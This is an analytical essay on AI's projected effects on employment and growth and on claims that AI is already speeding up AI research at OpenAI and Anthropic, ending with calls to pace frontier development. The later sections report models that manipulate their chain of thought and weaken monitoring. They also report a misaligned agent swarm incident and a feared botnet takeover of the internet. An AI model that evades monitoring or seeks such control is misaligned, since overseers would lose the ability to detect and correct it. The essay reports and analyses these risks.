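In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman wrote that within five years, programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice. Within ten years they would do assembly-line work and maybe become companions, and in later decades they would do almost everything. In a longer excerpt that John Clark (2023) posted to a discussion group, Altman also expected smart machines to help make smarter ones, a "recursive loop of innovation" that would quicken the pace. He warned that power would shift further from labour to capital, and that most people would end up worse off unless public policy adapted, according to a passage on ayjay's blog (2025).

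Altman sounded much calmer in "The Intelligence Age" in September 2024, where he wrote that most jobs would change more slowly than most people think and that he had no fear of people running out of things to do. He added that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable. His confidence that people would stay busy is compatible with his 2021 worry about who would be paid, because people can have plenty to do and still be poor.

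The best-known warning came from Amodei, who told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He also described a scenario he thought very possible, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and the government balances its budget, but "20% of people don't have jobs". He said much the same at Davos in January 2026, with growth of 5–10% and unemployment of 10–20%, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic CEO Warns of 10–20% Unemployment Alongside GDP Growth at Davos* (2026).

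Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs probably wouldn't be enough on its own to raise unemployment to the 20% he warned of. White-collar workers hold roughly 60% of US jobs. If we guess that a fifth of those jobs are entry-level, losing half of them would remove about 6% of all jobs. Even if none of these workers found other work, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 10%. To reach 20%, AI would also have to displace many experienced workers, or the lost wages would have to reduce spending enough to cause widespread layoffs elsewhere.

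Suleyman predicted a bigger change on a shorter deadline. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers, accountants and project managers, within 12 to 18 months, which means by August 2027 at the latest. He may have meant that AI would be able to do the tasks, or that employers would actually hand them over. If he meant only that AI would be able to do them, his prediction could come true without any change in how offices work.

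### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, economists at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which quantifies these possibilities by modelling the US economy up to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. They did not present the scenarios as predictions or assign them probabilities, and they wrote that their views were not necessarily Anthropic's.

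| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, white-collar workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

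Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) noted that the economy would double about every four and a half years at the extreme scenario's growth rate. In the substantial scenario, the economy would double about every 13 years, still growing faster than the 4.7% reached in 1999, the best year of the 1990s technology boom.

The extreme scenario shows how high growth and high unemployment could occur together. AI takes over much white-collar work, and the people who lose their jobs have to look for work elsewhere. A software engineer may find it hard to become an electrician, so many people stay unemployed for a long time even though employers in other trades badly need workers. Compared with a world without AI, wages end up 11.5% lower in white-collar work and 34% higher outside it.

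Workers as a whole gain almost nothing, because 45% of an economy 1.32 times as large is about the same amount as the 60% of the smaller economy they would have received without AI. Capital owners get nearly all the extra output, and their income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculated that a transfer of about 9% of GDP could make up the white-collar workers' losses and still leave everyone else well ahead, but noted that such transfers mostly do not happen by themselves. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told NPR, in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026), that policymakers "should get ready to spend".

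Unemployment in the extreme scenario is 11.9%, near the bottom of Amodei's range of 10–20%, and growth is about 15%, compared with the 10% he described. His combination of 20% unemployment and 10% growth is therefore worse than the most drastic scenario his company's economists published. It is still possible, because Korinek and colleagues found that if companies use AI widely but it makes work only slightly more productive, workers can lose a lot of income while the economy gains little.

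The model is much less informative about takeoff. In the extreme scenario, AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because researchers still have to do physical tasks and new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues called this figure surprising and probably too low. They left out some of the ways research speeds up automation, so the model cannot produce an explosion with any inputs. They also left out rapid progress in robotics. The model takes AI's capabilities as an assumption, so anyone who expects recursive self-improvement has to enter its results by hand.

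Official forecasters have also avoided the question. The White House paper *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated Hanson's view that AI able to do every human task would bring explosive growth, but mostly limited its own analysis to narrower AI.

### Why research could race ahead of jobs

In January 2026 the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* reported that many measures of AI investment, performance and adoption were doubling every few months. The economy takes decades to double. The difference is partly because AI started small, but there are also reasons to expect ordinary jobs to change more slowly than AI research, even if AI keeps improving quickly.

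AI's effect on the economy depends on how much people use it. In the Anthropic model, the share of tasks that AI affects is the share it can do multiplied by the share of those that people use it for. If AI can do 50% of the economy's tasks and people use it for 60% of those, it affects 30% of tasks. If people use it for only 20%, it affects 10%, and a company that announced a far better AI system would barely change the result. Korinek told NPR that if AI "can do amazing things but nobody uses it," it would have no economic impact.

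The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, that the share of US firms telling the Census Bureau they use AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in about 2031. New technologies often spread faster in the middle than at the start, so it may get there sooner. But the survey counts a firm whose staff occasionally use a chatbot the same as one that has automated a department, so the figure probably exaggerates how much work AI is doing.

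Even with full adoption, the tasks that AI can't do would limit how much output could grow. Korinek and colleagues assumed that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. In a hospital, for example, better paperwork does little to make up for a lack of nurses. Under their assumption, if AI made 30% of all tasks free and people moved to the remaining 70%, output could rise to at most 1 ÷ 0.7², or about twice its old level. It would then stop rising until AI took over more tasks or the other 70% improved.

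This limit applies to Musk's forecast. He reasoned that applied intelligence should be a proxy for economic growth, but a hundredfold increase in intelligence would not bring a hundredfold increase in houses or meals. To reach and sustain growth of 100% a year, AI would also have to take over physical work, and the number of robots would have to grow about as fast as the economy. Musk sells both AI and robots and presumably expects this, but he does not make that argument in his post.

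Regulation can preserve a job after AI has learned to do the work. If the law requires a licensed doctor to sign a prescription or a lawyer to appear in court, people will still pay for a doctor or lawyer, though each may be able to serve many more people.

Cheaper output may also raise demand. Suppose AI halves the human work needed to review a contract, and the price halves too. If clients then order twice as many reviews, law firms need as many people as before. If clients order only 50% more, firms need a quarter fewer people. Altman is confident that people will find things to do, and after earlier technologies they usually did, partly because demand rose in this way. But once AI can review contracts with no human work, extra orders no longer create jobs. Much of the disagreement between Altman and Amodei is about how soon AI will reach that point, and in how many occupations.

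These obstacles are much weaker inside an AI laboratory. The people who build a new model can start using it the same day. They do not need a licence to let it write code, and their employers want as much progress as they can get. Their main bottleneck is computing power for experiments. A laboratory could therefore double its pace of research in a year when most offices hardly changed, and the speedup would not appear in the job figures.

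### The figures up to December 2026

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. New claims for unemployment benefits had just fallen to their lowest in more than 57 years. However, unemployment fell because retirements and the government's immigration crackdown shrank the workforce. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Economists thought uncertainty, some of it about AI, was one reason companies were not filling vacancies.

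AI has also created jobs, though mostly outside offices. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reported that spending on data-centre construction reached an annual pace of $105 billion in October, nearly double that of a year before. Construction firms had added 95,000 jobs in 2026 and factories 101,000, after both had cut jobs in 2025. The paper attributed part of the recovery to the AI boom, and those jobs depend on companies continuing to build.

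Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) called this a rebuttal in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings. Both can be right, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei was forecasting the years up to 2030. However, the earliest end of Amodei's range, one year, has already proved wrong. For the rest of his forecast to come true, unemployment would have to rise by at least six percentage points by May 2030. There is enough time for that, since unemployment rose by about five points in under two years during the financial crisis that began in 2007.

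A national average can hide large losses in a small group, and the best evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their original "Canaries" study in 2025 had found a relative decline of 13%. Anthropic (2026) cited the earlier study in its economic policy framework as a sign that entry-level workers in exposed occupations had already seen weaker job growth. If such workers hold about 2% of all jobs, a 19% gap amounts to less than 0.4% of employment. Some of the affected workers will also have found other work or returned to study, so they do not count as unemployed.

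Remote work is another possible explanation for the decline. Jobs that AI can do on a computer are usually jobs that people can do from home, and beginners learn less when experienced colleagues are not in the room. Companies that moved online during the pandemic may therefore have stopped hiring juniors for reasons unrelated to AI. "Canaries" reported in 2025 that the decline did not come only from occupations suited to remote work, which counts against this explanation, though remote work may still account for part of the gap. Either way, the finding supports the direction of Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs, but the decline is far smaller than the loss of half of them.

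Productivity would show AI's effect even if nobody lost a job. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and by 2.1% over the year, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and the yearly rate is almost the same as the 2.2% average since late 2019. That average is higher than the 1.5% of 2007 to 2019, but most of the period it covers was before companies used AI much. At 2.1% a year, output per hour would double in 33 years.

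Workers' share of output fell to 53.0% in that quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The fall fits Altman's 2021 prediction that power would shift from labour to capital. But the share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't be the whole cause, and the figure alone doesn't show that AI contributed.

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, as Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. At the end of 2025 the rate had been 0.2%. Even 4.3% is less than half the rate Nadella asks for, and spending on building data centres adds to GDP before anyone knows whether their AI will make workers more productive. Musk's first deadline had not quite arrived in early December 2026. For him to be right, growth would have to more than double by the following June.

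Altman's first forecast from 2021 was correct. Chatbots could read legal documents and offer medical advice well before its March 2026 deadline. He made no claim about the number of lawyers or doctors. His assembly-line forecast runs until 2031.

The current data cannot rule out any of Anthropic's three scenarios, because they barely diverge until after 2027. Korinek and colleagues wrote that small effects so far would be equally consistent with a future in which AI never matters much to the economy and with the beginning of an extreme one. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two would show how fast AI's capabilities were rising and how fast companies were adopting it. Suleyman's deadline and Musk's first deadline will have passed by then.

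## Claims that AI is already speeding up AI research

Until 2026, the leaders of frontier AI companies mostly predicted that AI would speed up AI research. That year OpenAI and Anthropic said it was already happening, and in November METR published an estimate after eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. By late 2026 AI had barely affected national growth and job figures, but the companies had begun to publish figures about their own research departments. The claims about faster research are based on different measures, such as lines of code, hours of agent time and test scores, and one measure can rise a lot while another rises only a little.

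### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman predicted an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The term "intern" has no standard meaning when applied to software.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had met the first deadline, for a research intern. It defined a research intern as software that could do clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It did not say how often the system had to succeed or how much help it could have. OpenAI judged this itself, using its own measurements.

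One of those measurements shows how much help the agents needed. OpenAI had an AI classifier sort researchers' requests by how long a person would have taken and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Those tasks are shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition, and OpenAI wrote that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. This does not refute the claim, since human interns need steering too, but it does mean that OpenAI's intern is far from being able to complete a project on its own.

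OpenAI's researchers were using agents much more than before. In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people had worked. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every day of human labour. eWeek cautioned that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

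OpenAI also found that attendance fell at the office hours several of its teams held to help colleagues with broken experiments, because researchers were asking agents instead. One team stopped holding them. Planning had changed much less. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI wrote that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but that the overall pace would probably not rise as fast as the individual figures. For instance, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025. It did not say by what factor agents had sped up its research overall. It described its goal for 2028 as an automated researcher that works under human supervision, so achieving it would not amount to full recursive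 self-improvement.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Three months earlier, Anthropic had written in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that people could give Claude a vaguely specified engineering problem and leave it to find the method. In research, Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It was much weaker at choosing goals in both kinds of work, which Anthropic called the gap between AI today and a system that could design its own successor. Hassabis had similarly said in Davos that AI was still poor at deciding what to test.

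In September Anthropic added the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude mostly completes the work from a high-level prompt under supervision. By that measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A model might overrate what another version of itself had done, and outsiders could not check the tasks it rated. If it overrated the work equally in both months, the true share in August would be lower than 26%, but the rise would probably still be steep.

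The index measures who does the work, not how fast the company advances. Suppose the shares correspond to the time people used to spend. If the 26% that Claude leads now took no time and nothing else changed, Anthropic would work at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The limit would be 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. The index could therefore rise for a long time with only a moderate effect on speed, and then the last few percent would have a much larger effect. If Anthropic is right that Claude is weak at choosing goals, that work will be part of the last few percent.

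AI can also speed up the other 74% by assisting the people who lead it, which the index leaves out.

### From eight times the code to faster progress

Anthropic reported in "When AI builds itself" that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concluded from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled the average researcher's effective output, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before (Kwa 2026). He stressed that others at METR disagreed and that only Claude had checked his mathematics.

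A hypothetical example illustrates his reasoning. A researcher spends half her time coding and half on other work, such as reading results and choosing experiments. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of both, Amdahl's law limits her to twice her old output, and so twice as much useful code, even if coding takes no time. If she writes eight times as much code, either most of the extra code adds little, or code can replace some of her other work. For example, she might test an idea in an hour instead of spending a day deciding whether to test it.

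A standard economic formula for partial replacement makes a person's output proportional to the square root of the product of code and other work. Eight times the code, with other work unchanged, gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output. The result depends heavily on the weight given to coding, which is a half in this formula. With a weight of a third, output doubles, and with a quarter it rises 1.7-fold. One person in the LessWrong discussion of Kwa's note reported that easier coding let their team test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

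More research work is not the same as faster capability progress. Cotra's rough conversion gives the following results if better algorithms supplied half of past gains.

| Reported figure | Research labour | Improvement in algorithms | Progress in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x code, with coding weighted at a half | 2.8x | 1.7x | 1.3x |
| 3.1 agent-workdays, each worth a quarter of a human workday | 1.8x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
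| 3.1 agent-workdays, each worth a full human workday | 4.1x | 2x | 1.5x |

A laboratory could therefore produce eight times as much code while its models improve only 1.3 times as fast. This estimate is crude and could be too high or too low. For instance, it ignores any gains from agents making better use of the chips a laboratory already has, and it treats all labour as equally useful, though a laboratory may have plenty of coders but few people who know what to try next.

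People's own impressions are less reliable than this kind of estimate. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. METR later put the average overestimate of AI's effect on task time at 40 percentage points. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. People's tendency to misjudge AI's effect on their own work is more likely to have lasted, because it doesn't come from the tools.

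### METR inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys, figures on code and spending on agents, and records of how much individual staff had contributed. According to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff also held about 15 interviews with key staff and met often with the two researchers they considered best informed about the subject. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it thought too sensitive.

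METR's main measure was an index, modelled on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's models climbed the index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes the assessment's plainer statement that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

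That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty about the two rates. In a broader judgement, METR put the pace in October 2026 at around twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3x or 3x. Its staff disagreed, though most of those on the project accepted the doubling.

The unreleased models were important to the result. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then carried on at its old pace. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 9. The index gains 19 points that year, as it would if the pace had nearly doubled, but only 10 the next year. Anthropic finished training three newer, unreleased models between July and October, according to The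 Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Their scores continued the faster trend, which makes a single jump much less plausible. The scores also explain why METR's figure was higher than the 1.7x in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought AI's share had grown over time. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from increasing training compute faster than before. This partly answers the researchers who suspected that Anthropic was progressing faster simply by spending more on computing power, though computing power for experiments is a separate input.

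Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people. Anthropic staff told METR that fully autonomous work added much less, though METR saw signs that it would soon contribute more. The smaller contribution from autonomous work is consistent with the R&D Automation Index, since a 26% share of the work could not by itself produce a speed-up of this size.

In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains differ from company-wide gains. Under the conversion used above, even 12 times as much research labour would make capability improve only 2.2 times as fast, so the polls and the benchmark figure are closer than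 they look.

METR said it might have overestimated the acceleration because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, because causes other than AI had helped Anthropic's research, or because the company's early progress was unusually slow. METR also said it might have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates had recently risen again, because AI was taking over more research tasks, and because the index had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects. The German translation at uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives these reasons in full.

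The concern about easily checked tasks seems the most serious of these for claims about a takeoff. Epoch AI attached the same caveat to its own finding of acceleration, writing that harder-to-check tasks might not have sped up as much. Choosing a research direction is one of those tasks, because it can take months to find out whether the choice was good.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it used that right heavily. METR could say what kind of evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. It admitted that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models.

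Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the exact causes would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, although "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report with the company's own analysis.

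His argument about a roadmap is plausible, since a rival could copy a good method much more easily than discover one. But the same details would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration will last.

### Anthropic's September system card

On 22 September, six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, a report on its tests of the model. In the system card, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. In November, newspapers reported that Anthropic was moving twice as fast with AI's help, which seems to contradict that finding.

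The two findings are closer than they seem. Mowshowitz gives the system card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5x, which is consistent with 1.9x. Anthropic was also asking about the part of the speed-up that AI had caused. If AI caused 80% of the 0.9x increase METR found, AI alone brought the pace to about 1.7x, which is less than double. METR also had later data, since one of the three unreleased models finished training in September or October. METR thought other causes had driven much of the acceleration in late 2025, so it was not claiming that AI had kept the pace doubled all year.

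However, if the same 80% share holds across METR's confidence interval, AI's part of the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.4x to 2.4x, so it is unclear whether that part has passed 2x. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR found the sample in Anthropic's staff survey too small and the questions too coarse, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. METR also read the public and private versions of the August risk report. It found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly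 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra

In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to what a model can do. It was the first model OpenAI had released with that rating, though an unreleased one may have reached it earlier. The 2025 edition of the framework defined High as roughly the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. If that doubled research labour, capability would improve about 1.2 times as fast under Cotra's conversion. The next level, Critical, required either progress about five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months, or an AI that outperformed human research scientists.

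Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the five tests in the system card. In one, the model reads the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment and has to find the cause. In another, it has to write a small program that runs faster on an OpenAI chip than an existing version and gives the same output. In the other three, it has to shorten the training of a small language model, improve a trained model on a particular task within a fixed budget, and build models that predict accurately from competition data. Mowshowitz called the gain on the small language model test a huge jump, and took it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from barely useful to very useful at a task.

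All five are real parts of AI research, but in each one someone else has chosen the problem. They are therefore good evidence that Astra can do an engineer's work, but little evidence of whether it could set a research agenda. Mowshowitz thought they were too few to give a full picture, but good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside OpenAI.

OpenAI did not give the High rating to GPT-6.2 Sol, the model it released alongside Astra, even though the two scored almost the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index. METR relied on a similar index at Anthropic, so two models with similar scores on that index may also differ in how much they help with research.

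### Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

METR's 1.9x speed-up could still be a one-off. The strongest evidence for a self-feeding loop is that METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would clearly stop further progress over the next 12 months. But METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more data, and was not confident in this conclusion.

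Anthropic may also have been catching up with OpenAI, which would explain at least part of the trend. Mowshowitz, who largely accepts METR's findings, notes that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the Epoch index, and that their best models were level by November. A company that is behind can copy methods already shown to work, and it may grow its budget faster than the leader. Its progress would then slow once it drew level, even if AI continued to help. Google DeepMind's own index showed a much smaller acceleration in 2026, which could have been chance. This fits the explanation, but it could also mean that Google uses AI less effectively in its research.

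New methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found that capability began to rise faster at about the time in 2024 when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI was doing little research then. METR's comparison partly allows for that earlier acceleration, because the earlier period in its broader judgement starts in March 2024, so the doubling comes on top of much of the gain from reasoning models.

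Naam's estimate that the loop must become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself is the most direct challenge to predictions of an explosion. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, it would put k at about 0.1 to 0.2. If some outside cause made progress 10% faster, the better AI that resulted would add another 1 to 2%, each further round would add a tenth to a fifth as much as the one before, and the total speedup would level off at about 11% to 12.5%. About 80 to 90% of the speedup would still have to come from outside the loop, for instance from more chips or money.

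Naam wrote in September, before METR's assessment. METR's 80% figure does not contradict him, because it measures something other than k. AI can account for most of this year's speed-up even if k is small, because companies improved that AI largely by spending more on it. Estimating k would require knowing how much faster research would have gone if the AI had been slightly better and everything else had stayed the same, which benchmark scores alone do not show.

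People who expect a loop have mostly extrapolated from the recent figures. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, did this with Anthropic's automation data. Mowshowitz quotes his result that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might plausibly have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. The two published shares are consistent with very different dates. If the share keeps rising by about 25 points every six months, it reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% in early 2028. If it instead follows the S-shaped curve often used to model the spread of technology, and Claude led 1% of the work in February 2026, it passes 90% by February 2027. It could also stall well below either figure if Claude does not get better at choosing goals.

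Cautious forecasts have been unreliable too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. METR's entire confidence interval is above that range. Mowshowitz also placed the result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence follows within about a year. Being ahead of the scenario so far does not make its ending more certain, because the scenario also assumes that the feedback loop grows stronger once people stop being the bottleneck. METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks would help test that assumption, but Anthropic redacted it.

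## From predicting acceleration to asking for limits on it

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Ten months later he asked Congress to limit how soon a new model may help build the next one, and on the same day Altman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may surpass people. Neither man wanted to stop building more capable AI, but their companies now expected AI to speed up its own development, perhaps faster than researchers could learn to control it.

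### Proposals without a speed limit

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that on 4 June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic called for a global agreement to temporarily pause frontier development, or at least slow it down. They gave few details. According to Scientific American, Anthropic loosely modelled the proposal on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading laboratories would have to take part, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine.

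Amodei's own proposal that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for outside experts to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner. The government would then be able to block or reverse a model's release. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground.

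Until then Anthropic had mostly supported laws that make companies disclose their safety procedures. Amodei had feared that stricter laws written before the risks were clear would fail to address them. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's own safety policy, where he thought minor rules could easily take up 95% of the compliance work.

A rule about release does little to slow a takeoff. A company can use a model in its own research for months before selling it, and recursive self-improvement happens during that internal use. Amodei included automated research among the dangers to test for, but the penalty for failing the test was still a blocked release. He wrote that governments might need harsher measures if AI came to resemble material for nuclear weapons more than aircraft, perhaps relatively soon, but he did not want to call for them before the evidence supported them.

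Many employees of AI companies also wanted restraint. In July, 1,134 of them, at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei adopted the phrase in September. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) counts the letter among the forerunners of OpenAI's later proposal.

### Pachocki's call for caution

On 6 September, the day OpenAI announced that it had built its research intern, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published *An Alien Mind*, an essay on the dangers of going further. He wrote that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution" (Pachocki, 2026). Newspapers quoted the sentence widely, and The Tribune's *No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise* attributes it to the essay.

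Pachocki said internal results led him to strongly expect that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He worried that control would not keep up. Companies train models to act on certain values, but a model may fail to apply them in situations unlike those in training. So OpenAI also monitors the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The company avoids rewarding or punishing this reasoning so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention.

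Pachocki wrote that this monitoring was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company has to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, has also made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning. Monitoring the chain of thought cannot reveal that part of their ability.

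He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

But Pachocki was also steering OpenAI's research towards self-improvement, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He said that greatly accelerating the field might not be right for researchers collectively. His best argument for training smarter models quickly was that defenders would need them to counter other people's AI. If every laboratory reasons this way, each will keep speeding up while hoping for an agreement to slow down, which is why he wanted governments involved.

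Some critics objected to the proposed remedy or the lack of evidence. According to Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI*, which relays a BBC report, Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge thought an automated AI researcher was no substitute for stricter regulation. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, agreed with the warning but said people might take it for self-interested hype unless OpenAI explained its concrete reasons. Pachocki had cited internal results without publishing them, though he released some of OpenAI's measurements in November.

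### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He defined pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outside evaluators to confirm it. He said this did not mean halting training and that progress would "still seem fast".

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face incident, after which he worried that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027) an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The first reason strengthens the second, because faster progress leaves less time to fix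 a fault before it appears in a stronger model.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
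3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Evaluators can report publicly on how fast a company is moving, as METR later did at Anthropic, but their presence does not slow the company down. The second and third steps would slow it down, but Anthropic could not take either alone.

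Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for one. He thought nobody could have used the extra time well, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". By 2026, models showed many of the faults that researchers needed to understand, and he now thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

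This resembles OpenAI's 2023 argument that researchers learn more in a year with strong models than in a year without them. Pachocki's history of the field gives it some support, since researchers could not monitor a chain of thought until models produced one. But safety researchers already had enough to work on in 2023. Soares told Altman that year that they would need many years to catch up even if work on capabilities stopped at once. Amodei has a good case that time became more valuable between 2023 and 2026, but a weaker case that it had little value before then.

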